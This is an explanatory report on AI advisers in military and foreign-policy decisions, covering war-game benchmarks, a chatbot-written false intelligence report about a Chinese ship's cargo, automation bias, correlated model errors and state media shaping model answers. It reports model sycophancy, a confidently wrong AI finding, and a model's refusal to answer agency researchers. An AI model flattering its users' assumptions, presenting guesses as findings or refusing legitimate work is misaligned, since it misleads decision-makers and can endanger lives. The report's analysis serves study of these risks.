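Without that last step, an adviser can score well simply by being peaceful. Suppose the rival is about to attack in 20 of 100 crises, and two advisers each recommend mobilising in 20 of the 100. The first recommends it in 4 of the 20 dangerous crises and 16 of the 80 harmless ones. The second recommends it in 16 of the dangerous ones and 4 of the harmless ones. Their escalation rates are identical, but the first adviser's recommendations to mobilise are right 20 per cent of the time and the second's 80 per cent.

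The adviser should also be free to write its own answer. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options in a sample of their nuclear questions, 14 of 24 answers on arms control rejected them all, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. A good adviser might also ask for more information, such as whether the fuel lorries came to the air base again last night, before recommending anything, but the multiple-choice questions did not offer that option.

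Finding rare recommendations takes many runs of the same question. If a model recommends a nuclear strike once in 100 answers, 300 runs still have a 5 per cent chance of missing it. Repeating the question costs little because it needs no people. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, from CSIS, the Washington research centre whose researchers led both benchmarks, recommends that governments make such testing routine.

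Experiments with human teams are expensive because they need so many teams. If 15 per cent of teams with a human staff chose to attack and an AI adviser doubled that to 30 per cent, researchers would need about 120 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Lamparth and colleagues had 48 teams in total.

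## What happens when AI output enters a military staff's work?

War games put a model in charge of a country or ask it what a country should do. In a real headquarters, a model's output is more likely to reach the commander as a paragraph in a report or an entry on a target list, and the commander may not know that AI was involved. In spring 2026, an incorrect paragraph of this kind contributed to the US launching aircraft to intercept a Chinese ship.

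### What armed forces are using

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, published an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy" in January 2026. In it he promised American AI models to all three million of the Pentagon's military and civilian staff, at every classification level, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Most of them would use GenAI.mil, an internal platform for commercial chatbots that Hegseth had launched a month earlier. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* lists research, formatting documents and analysing video among the platform's intended uses. It has a reported 1.3 million users, over 40 per cent of the people it is meant for.

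Maven, a more specialised system, began in 2017 as a project to pick out objects in drone footage automatically. The current version, supplied by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, video and other intelligence, and suggests targets. It generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day of the Iran war and helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Washington Post figures cited by Air Force Times.

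Staff have also used general chatbots in wartime. The Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS carried a claim that US Central Command, which ran the campaign against Iran, used Anthropic's Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official interviewed by i24NEWS, guessed that the work was more mundane, such as answering questions about events in Iran or interpreting its media. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has since turned to OpenAI after a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

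Israel began using AI to analyse intelligence and select targets more than ten years ago, and Russia and China are now hurrying to do the same, according to *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, an article on the US–China rivalry in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai. Private companies can now do some of this work too. The OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026) records that during the Iran war, private Chinese companies used AI to analyse satellite images and public data, then posted American troop movements on social media.

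The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* says that some AI-generated products go to senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. The Pentagon also uses AI to write reports that Congress requires, and it is unclear how staff check them, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026).

### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN first reported the best-known mistake so far. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) relies on anonymous sources, and other outlets have repeated its account with small differences.

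During the war, US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, produced some intelligence about the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and produced a finding that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it across the military.

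The report caused immediate alarm because the United States was fighting a war over Iran's nuclear ambitions. Four sources told CNN that the military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to passages that Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation. They found that AI had helped write it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

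CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. Accounts differ on who combined the secret and public information. Most say the chatbot did, which suggests a government system with access to classified files. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave the chatbot both. That could also be done with a commercial product, but it would be a serious security breach. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", so the type of chatbot may have made little difference to accuracy.

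Nobody has published the analyst's question or what the manifest listed. The wording of the question could change the explanation of what went wrong. "What is this material used for?" is neutral, while "I think these are centrifuge parts, am I right?" invites the sycophancy that Dubois and colleagues measured. The manifest matters because many industrial goods, such as vacuum pumps and carbon fibre, have both civilian and nuclear uses, so the chatbot may have drawn a poor inference from a real item rather than inventing one. It is also unclear who ordered the aircraft to take off, whether the president knew, and why somebody took a second look. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

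People can make the same mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia. The inspectors found no such ingredients. The episode angered Beijing but nobody fired a shot, so the source who said the 2026 report almost started a war may have been exaggerating. But an armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port.

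AI makes this type of mistake easier to repeat, because an analyst can ask a chatbot the same question about every ship in the region. Suppose one ship in 1,000 carries nuclear parts, and the chatbot flags 90 per cent of those ships and 1 per cent of the innocent ones. Out of 100,000 ships, it would flag 90 that carry nuclear parts and 999 that don't, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged ships would be carrying them. A commander who heard only that the system was wrong about 1 per cent of innocent ships could easily think that a flagged ship was almost certain to be carrying nuclear parts.

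In this case, people kept the final decision and checked the intelligence before they acted. Toyo Keizai finds some reassurance in this, and it is the main argument that existing safeguards work. But the check came after the aircraft had taken off, and one source told CNN that AI had produced similar falsehoods elsewhere in the intelligence community. If a last-minute check catches 95 per cent of false reports, the chance that at least one of 14 false reports will get through is 51 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

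### The school in Minab

At the start of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that about 120 children were killed, while Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports about 175 to 180 deaths, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

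The best-supported explanation is an out-of-date record. According to Air Force Times, sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had worked out the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. If so, part of the failure was that existing information did not reach the people who needed it.

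Accounts differ on whether AI shares the blame for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign say the fault was human. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was to blame, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that his forces used AI tools to help pick targets but that humans approved the strike. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

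The two sides may partly be answering different questions. No public evidence suggests that software itself misidentified a school as a barracks. But software can repeat a wrong database entry and present it as a current target. One investigator could call that a human error, because people should have updated the database, while another could say the system should have flagged the entry's age. Palantir's statement could be accurate even if the second investigator is right.

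The pace of the campaign may matter more than either. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though staff had longer than that to check each one because many people worked at once and planners had time to prepare targets before the war. Suppose that one record in 500 is out of date in a way that would get civilians killed. A force that strikes 1,000 targets a day should expect two such mistakes on the first day, before anyone has learned from them, while one that strikes 50 a day would make one about every ten days and could look for similar errors after the first.

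Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Decoder reports that he also said the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. On this view, AI let the military choose targets faster than its remaining specialists could check them. The decision to go so fast would then be a human failure that AI had made possible. It is still unclear whether anyone verified the school's record before the strike.

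### From a guess to an official finding

The layout of an intelligence report used to give readers a rough idea of how much work lay behind it, because a collector, a reports officer and usually an analyst had to handle the material before it looked official. In the ship case, one analyst alone put a chatbot's guess into that format. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. They had no obvious reason to doubt this one.

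The same problem occurs outside the military. The consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI in business after the research group GPTZero found false claims in its case studies, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*. KPMG's well-known name and the report's professional layout had presumably reassured readers too.

Readers also lose track of where a claim came from. In the invented case of the mechanic at the air base, an editor who cuts the word "probably" removes a useful warning, but an officer can still go back and find the mechanic. When a chatbot infers something about a cargo, there is no witness to find. An official who traces the claim back will find some real documents and has to notice that none of them contains the conclusion.

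An official's belief about the source of a claim can change a decision, even when the report's wording stays the same. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a ship is carrying nuclear parts, and then reads that it is. If the official knows the claim is a chatbot's guess, they might judge the report twice as likely to appear if the parts are on board as if they are not. The chance should then rise to 33 per cent. If the official believes that experienced analysts have confirmed the claim, and judges the report 20 times as likely to appear if the parts are on board, the chance rises to 83 per cent. Many commanders would keep watching the ship at 33 per cent and send a boarding party at 83 per cent.

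Pressure to work faster makes it less likely that anyone will check AI output. Some officials told CNN that AI was putting pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. The Cipher Brief points out that an analyst can now get a machine-generated connection between two pieces of evidence in seconds but may wait hours or days for other agencies to comment or for somebody to validate the sources. Once drafting takes a minute instead of a week, a day of checking accounts for nearly all of the delay, and an impatient superior will look there first for time to save.

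The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has argued that waiting has drawbacks too. He said in a speech that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free way to adopt new technology, because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). His point is fair when a rival could strike first or a target could vanish within minutes. It is weaker for a cargo ship, which rarely covers more than 500 nautical miles in a day. Unless the ship was close to port, officials probably had time to read the original intelligence before they sent aircraft.

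### Would an officer catch the mistake?

Armed forces usually answer these worries by promising to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person has to approve the machine's suggestions. This is a safeguard only if that person rejects some suggestions, and mostly the bad ones. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that one of CNN's sources complained that there was "no real guidance" on how human approval would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. Futurism's *Moral Hazard* quotes analysts who fear that commanders who are supposed to confirm AI-generated targets independently will defer to the AI.

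Psychologists were studying this automation bias long before chatbots. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid and some without. They told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that the instruments were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, about 65 per cent of its users followed the recommendation.

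Trained crews have made similar mistakes in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later concluded that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. But Patriot crews have seconds to decide, so these deaths are more relevant to staff using Maven on a busy night than to staff reading a written report about a ship.

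The largest experiment on national security is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Most then got a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied how well tested the adviser was said to be and compared people by how much they knew about AI.

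People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and that tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. People's answers also depended on how hard the task was, how confident they were in themselves and how the adviser was described.

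If the same pattern holds among soldiers, a short course may be worse than none. GenAI.mil has given over a million people some experience of chatbots, and many of them have probably gone from being suspicious of AI to trusting it too readily. Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. That fits the pattern, but age is a poor measure of knowledge of AI.

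The experiment cannot show how officers behave, because its participants were members of the public who risked nothing by misidentifying an aircraft. The adviser also gave only a one-word suggestion, whereas a chatbot can produce fluent arguments for its advice. Researchers studying officers have mostly asked about their attitudes, as Paul Lushenko, an American army officer and scholar, did at US war colleges in 2023. What officers say about trusting AI may not predict how they use its output during an operation.

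In January 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school found that people who use language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender", Defense One reports. In their first experiment, people answered reasoning questions with access to an AI that was sometimes rigged to be wrong. Compared with people who had no AI, they were about 25 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

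On those figures, an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time would raise average accuracy by 23 points (0.95 × 25 − 0.05 × 15). A headquarters that measured the average would correctly conclude that the tool was a great help. But its staff would be less accurate than before in the 5 per cent of cases where the AI was wrong, which could include a school or a Chinese ship.

Experienced staff are best placed to catch such errors, but they may lose the habit of objecting. Defense One quotes a warning that AI systems can discourage veteran analysts from using the intuition they need to spot rare exceptions. An analyst with a bad feeling about a target can't easily use it to argue against a page of AI-written reasoning.

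The pace of work can also reduce approval to a formality. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on a target that an AI system called Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to his sources, the army knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The check would have caught few of these errors, since a man marked by mistake would pass it as easily as a fighter. The Israeli army denied that it worked this way. It said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

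### One number and three agencies

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Columbia University, has long studied how leaders judge their adversaries. In a November essay in TIME, *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, Yarhi-Milo (2026) warned that AI could hand leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". Developers train the models on human writing, and users ask questions that reflect what they already believe. The essay also covers what may happen when an AI combines the opinions of many experts. Head Topics summarises the argument in *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*.

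Yarhi-Milo uses the example of the 2011 decision to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Barack Obama's advisers had seen much the same intelligence, but their estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden was there ranged from about 40 to 95 per cent. Yarhi-Milo imagines an AI that merges their views into a probability of 63.7 per cent. The figure looks precise, but it leaves out the disagreement, the assumptions behind it, and how each adviser weighed the risks of acting against those of waiting.

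Obama later made a similar complaint, that the estimates he received disguised uncertainty instead of informing him. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser replied in a 2015 article that a president still needs an overall probability when the choice cannot wait, and that treating a range of estimates as a coin toss discards information. Both points can be right, because disagreement among the estimates matters most when there is time to investigate it.

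A president who has to decide tonight might reasonably do the same thing whether every adviser says 64 per cent or half say 95 and half say 33, which also averages 64. But if the advisers are split over a single fact, such as whether a courier still works for bin Laden, another week of surveillance could settle it and move the estimate close to 95 or 33. An AI that reported only the average would leave out the best reason for waiting. It could just as easily report the range and the disputed fact, so the problem is more with that kind of summary than with AI.

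Yarhi-Milo expects the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services to rely on the same underlying models, built from overlapping data. Their assessments could then agree because of a correlated error, which is the same mistake made by several advisers who share a model, data or assumptions. Yarhi-Milo calls the result "synthetic consensus".

Suppose an official again starts with a 20 per cent belief that a ship is carrying nuclear parts, or odds of 1:4. Three agencies each report that it is. Each agency makes such a report 80 per cent of the time when the parts are on board and 20 per cent of the time when they are not, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the agencies worked independently, the official should multiply the odds by 4 for each report. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1 (50 per cent), then 4:1 (80 per cent), then 16:1 (94 per cent).

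If all three reports repeat one answer from one model, the second and third add no evidence, and the official should stay at 50 per cent. Agencies that share a model will often be somewhere between this case and fully independent answers. The table's third column assumes that half the time they all repeat the model's answer and half the time each agency reaches its own.

| Reports that agree | Fully independent | Shared answer half the time | Three copies of one answer |
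|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 61% | 50% |

Matching reports are much weaker evidence if the agencies even occasionally repeat a common answer. If they do so one time in ten, three matching reports should raise the official's confidence to only 83 per cent, rather than the 94 per cent that independent reports would justify. This is because three agencies that make the same false claim are much more likely to have shared one mistake than to have made it separately.

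Human agencies already mistake repeated checks for confirmation when their sources share the same gap. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had put a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address. Officials had checked the target against several databases, and each check seemed to confirm the last, but none of the databases showed that the embassy had moved there.

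Sharing a model can improve the answer. If three independent agencies are each right 75 per cent of the time, a majority of them will be right 84 per cent of the time. If all three adopt a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, that figure rises to 90 per cent. The harm comes when a leader is too confident in the result. A leader who starts with no opinion and treats the three matching reports as independent, each 90 per cent reliable, will be 99.9 per cent sure instead of 90 per cent, and might see no point in asking for another check.

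The agencies may not all use the same model. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists Pentagon deals involving Grok, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, and officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. CNN's sources saw this as a weakness because there is no single way to verify the output. Using different tools may also give some protection against shared mistakes.

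Checking one chatbot's answer against another's probably gives limited protection, because rival companies train their models on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Different chatbots can also repeat the same error if they read the same faulty manifest.

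Yarhi-Milo proposes designing AI as a "benevolent antagonist" that offers the strongest competing explanations, separates facts from inferences and makes uncertainty visible. That could help with a merged probability, since an AI can list the disagreements it has found. It helps less with a shared mistake, because an antagonist that runs on the same model may share it too. An official who has been told three times that a ship is carrying nuclear parts would learn more from a different kind of source. Suppose the official has correctly stopped at 50 per cent, and a port inspector then reports seeing the containers packed and noticing nothing suspicious. Suppose also that this report is three times as likely if the cargo is innocent. The probability should fall to 25 per cent, and more agencies repeating the model's answer should not change it.

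## Who decides what the AI adviser says?

If several agencies rely on the same model, whoever shapes that model influences all of them. Its supplier decides how to train it and what customers may do with it. The people who build it, buy it and write its instructions have careers to protect, even though the model does not. A leader can replace a model that gives unwelcome answers. Censorship can distort the text a model learns from, and foreign states can fill the internet with their own account of events.

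### The president's own model

A leader can get a flattering model without tampering with one, by trying several and keeping the most agreeable. Asking the same question until the wanted answer comes up has much the same effect. The leader's staff can also write standing instructions that the model receives before every question, and a minister who later sees the answer may never see those instructions.

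In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) expects presidents to acquire their own AI adviser, because company bosses and the president's subordinates already use AI. DiNapoli imagines a single screen for the president with separate AI agents behind it, each drawing on its own secret and public data. One might prepare briefings, another check the law and another look for flaws in the president's plans. Keeping their data separate could stop one agent's invented facts from reaching the others.

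Few laws would constrain such a system. Most rules on the US government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president need not obey. The Fourth Amendment would still restrict searches of Americans' data, and the Presidential Records Act would probably require the White House to keep some of the questions and answers. Congress could refuse to pay for the system unless it saved these records. The Constitution may also forbid a president to hand certain decisions to a machine, though no court has ruled on that. None of these rules would make the system's advice candid, and DiNapoli warns that a sycophantic adviser could create an echo chamber at the top of government.

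DiNapoli was responding to Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who describes a model that would pass the president's views down to officials rather than pass information up to the president. Officials would have to consult this "oracle" before they acted. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith, in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, that it would learn from the president's speeches and posts, and that aides would regularly show the president a sample of the model's decisions and ask for comments. Ordinary chatbots learn to flatter from similar feedback, but here all the ratings would come from the president. That method suits a system meant to imitate the president, but it would be a bad way to train one meant to give advice.

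Goldsmith, also a law professor, doubted that a model could reliably learn a president's wishes. The example was a second American strike on a suspected drug boat in September 2025, which Donald Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have wanted it as long as it caused no trouble, and conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable. Goldsmith also objected that officials learn things by arguing with one another, including facts the president did not know. Rozenshtein replied that nobody knows how much of that deliberation a government needs, and that it is fair to compare the model with today's staff, who are not perfect agents either.

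An oracle could also make human yes-men worse. In the earlier example based on Prendergast's model, a worker whose evidence pointed to a 100-day war reported 25 days, because the boss seemed to expect 10. The worker's guess at the boss's view was typically out by 40 days. If an oracle cut that error to 20 days, the worker would put about 95 per cent of the weight on the boss's view and report 14. Even after correcting for the slant as well as possible, the boss would typically be wrong by about 78 days, compared with 80 with no worker. This assumes that the boss still rewards agreement, but a president who installs an oracle clearly signals to staff that agreement matters.

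Presidents have some reason to be wary of dissent. Rivals inside a government may want to sabotage a policy or pass power to another faction, so presidents have to discourage disloyalty. They have also usually reached office by persisting when others predicted failure. Suppose one adviser in five is a saboteur who objects to everything, while loyal advisers object to 80 per cent of bad plans and 10 per cent of good ones. A president who first thinks a plan is equally likely to be good or bad should be 75 per cent sure it is bad after hearing an adviser object, compared with 89 per cent if all advisers were loyal. The objection also raises the chance that the adviser is a saboteur from 20 to 36 per cent. If the president dismisses everyone who objects, nearly two-thirds of those dismissed will be loyal, and the remaining staff will learn to keep quiet.

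An AI adviser can still have this problem, even though it belongs to no faction. A president may think that the company that made it does, and treat the model's objections as the company's.

### Advice based on censored data

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could turn the concentration of information, long a weakness of dictatorships, into an advantage. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argued instead that AI can undermine autocracies by reinforcing "their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). Officials whose careers depend on statistics distort them, and AI trained on those statistics repeats the government's own beliefs back to it. Biased systems are a problem in democracies too, but more people there are free to point out the mistakes before they compound.

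Citizens' fear of speaking openly also distorts the data. Suppose 30 of every 100 people oppose the government but only three of them dare to say so, while all 70 supporters speak freely. An AI that learns from what people say would put opposition at about 4 per cent (3 out of 73). Ten times as much text would make that figure look more precise without correcting it. If a crisis then emboldened half of the opponents to speak, measured opposition would jump to about 18 per cent (15 out of 85), although nobody had changed their mind.

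Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, admits that the 2022 essay made "plausibility claims" and describes a proper test by Eddie Yang, a political scientist. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a model that a Chinese company had used to rate posts for political sensitivity. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reports that the AI was less accurate the more censorship there had already been, and that its accuracy fell further during crises. Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that suppressing dissent leaves fewer examples for a machine to learn from, while users keep inventing new puns and euphemisms.

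More censored data hardly improved the model, but Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which was uncensored, improved it considerably. People writing abroad, though, do not talk quite as people in China would if they were free. Yang was also testing a tool for censors, and a system that misses a coded joke about the Communist Party might still give sound advice about a foreign navy. The result therefore supports the essay's argument about public opinion more than its broader claim about decisions.

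A newer and much larger study, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tests whether government text changes what models say. The researchers compared a public collection of 189 million Chinese web documents with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.6 per cent of the documents shared long passages with those articles, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

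To test whether such text has any effect, the researchers trained a small open model further on it. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 per cent of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

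The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. On subjects unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their own borders, models also described governments with less press freedom more favourably when asked in the local language than in English. The team later found the same patterns in newer models.

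Chinese speakers might write more warmly about China whether or not the state interferes. The retraining experiment makes that explanation less likely, though it used far less data than a commercial developer would. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data they used to train their models.

These findings support part of the 2022 argument, because AI does repeat a government's words back to it. But they also suggest that a leader could get a less flattering answer by asking in English. That may not work with a domestic model. Of nine newer models the team compared, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

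### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers influence answers more directly than governments do. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI acknowledged a change that had steered its Grok chatbot towards a particular political topic. Leaders can look into a human adviser's record and loyalties. But *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) points out that politicians cannot inspect a model's training data or the aims its developer trained it towards.

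The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest conflict so far over a supplier's control of military AI. This account comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon wanted it on GenAI.mil and asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor enforce the contract through the software.

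Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that no supplier would hold a veto over the department, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, the day before the attack on Iran began, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

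In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hidden, and relied mainly on a loss of "trust". The judge found this hard to believe, because the Pentagon had kept negotiating and had told Anthropic after the ban that they were "very close". The court accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

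A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's separate exclusion from Pentagon contracts under a broader law. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company did nothing further to the model. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. The agency, probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The dissenting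 judge thought the law required malicious intent, which nobody had found.

As a result, in late 2026 Anthropic is shut out of Pentagon contracts but can work for other agencies, MeriTalk reports. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

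Both sides have a serious case. AFPI, a think tank allied with Trump, argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive. AFPI also argues that a supplier's conditions can endanger an operation even if the supplier doesn't intend to sabotage it. But a manufacturer that knows its product is unreliable for some purpose should be able to say so and refuse to sell it for that purpose. Anthropic had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

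Neither of the two restrictions covered advice to leaders, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. The dispute matters for advice mainly because of how other suppliers may respond. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A supplier facing losses that large has a reason to make its next model more accommodating to the Pentagon.

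An AI adviser that objects to a plan can explain why it will probably fail and still help to carry it out, whereas one that refuses leaves the commander without help. The Pentagon complained about refusals, and a careful supplier could reduce those without making the model more agreeable. But if officials react angrily to objections as well, the supplier may decide to reduce both. There is no public evidence yet that any supplier has done so.

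### What counts as neutral?

American policy also covers the content of answers. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The models should acknowledge uncertainty, and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order allows exceptions for national security systems. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for the Pentagon to avoid models whose ideological tuning interferes with truthful answers, and for tests of objectivity.

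The concern behind this policy has some basis. Lucau and Voicu cite a 2025 test on 2,500 political statements in which every leading model scored left of centre. But such questionnaires may be a poor guide to the practical advice models give. When Lucau and Voicu asked six models to reconstruct the official reasons for 15 Romanian bills, the main problem was lack of knowledge. The models did well on routine bills, such as those putting European rules into national law, but made up plausible reasons for politically unusual ones. A president is more likely to ask about unusual cases than routine ones.

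The harder problem is deciding who judges neutrality. If the judges are officials who depend on the president, they may mark down an accurate answer because it contradicts administration policy. Through them, the AI would be judged by whether it agrees with the president, much as workers in Prendergast's theory are judged by whether they agree with their boss. The order also would not stop a president from asking for slanted advice, since it permits judgements that the user requests. A demand for truthfulness could still help an agency reject a sycophantic model, provided the tests use questions with known answers.

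### Foreign states and the open web

Foreign governments can influence a model without access to it, because developers train models on text from the web and many chatbots also search the web before answering. State outlets tend to be free, while many commercial news organisations charge readers or block AI companies. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state media articles and finds that state outlets supply up to 17.8 per cent of web text in Uyghur. An intelligence agency that asks a model about little-known places may therefore rely heavily on the government it is trying to understand.

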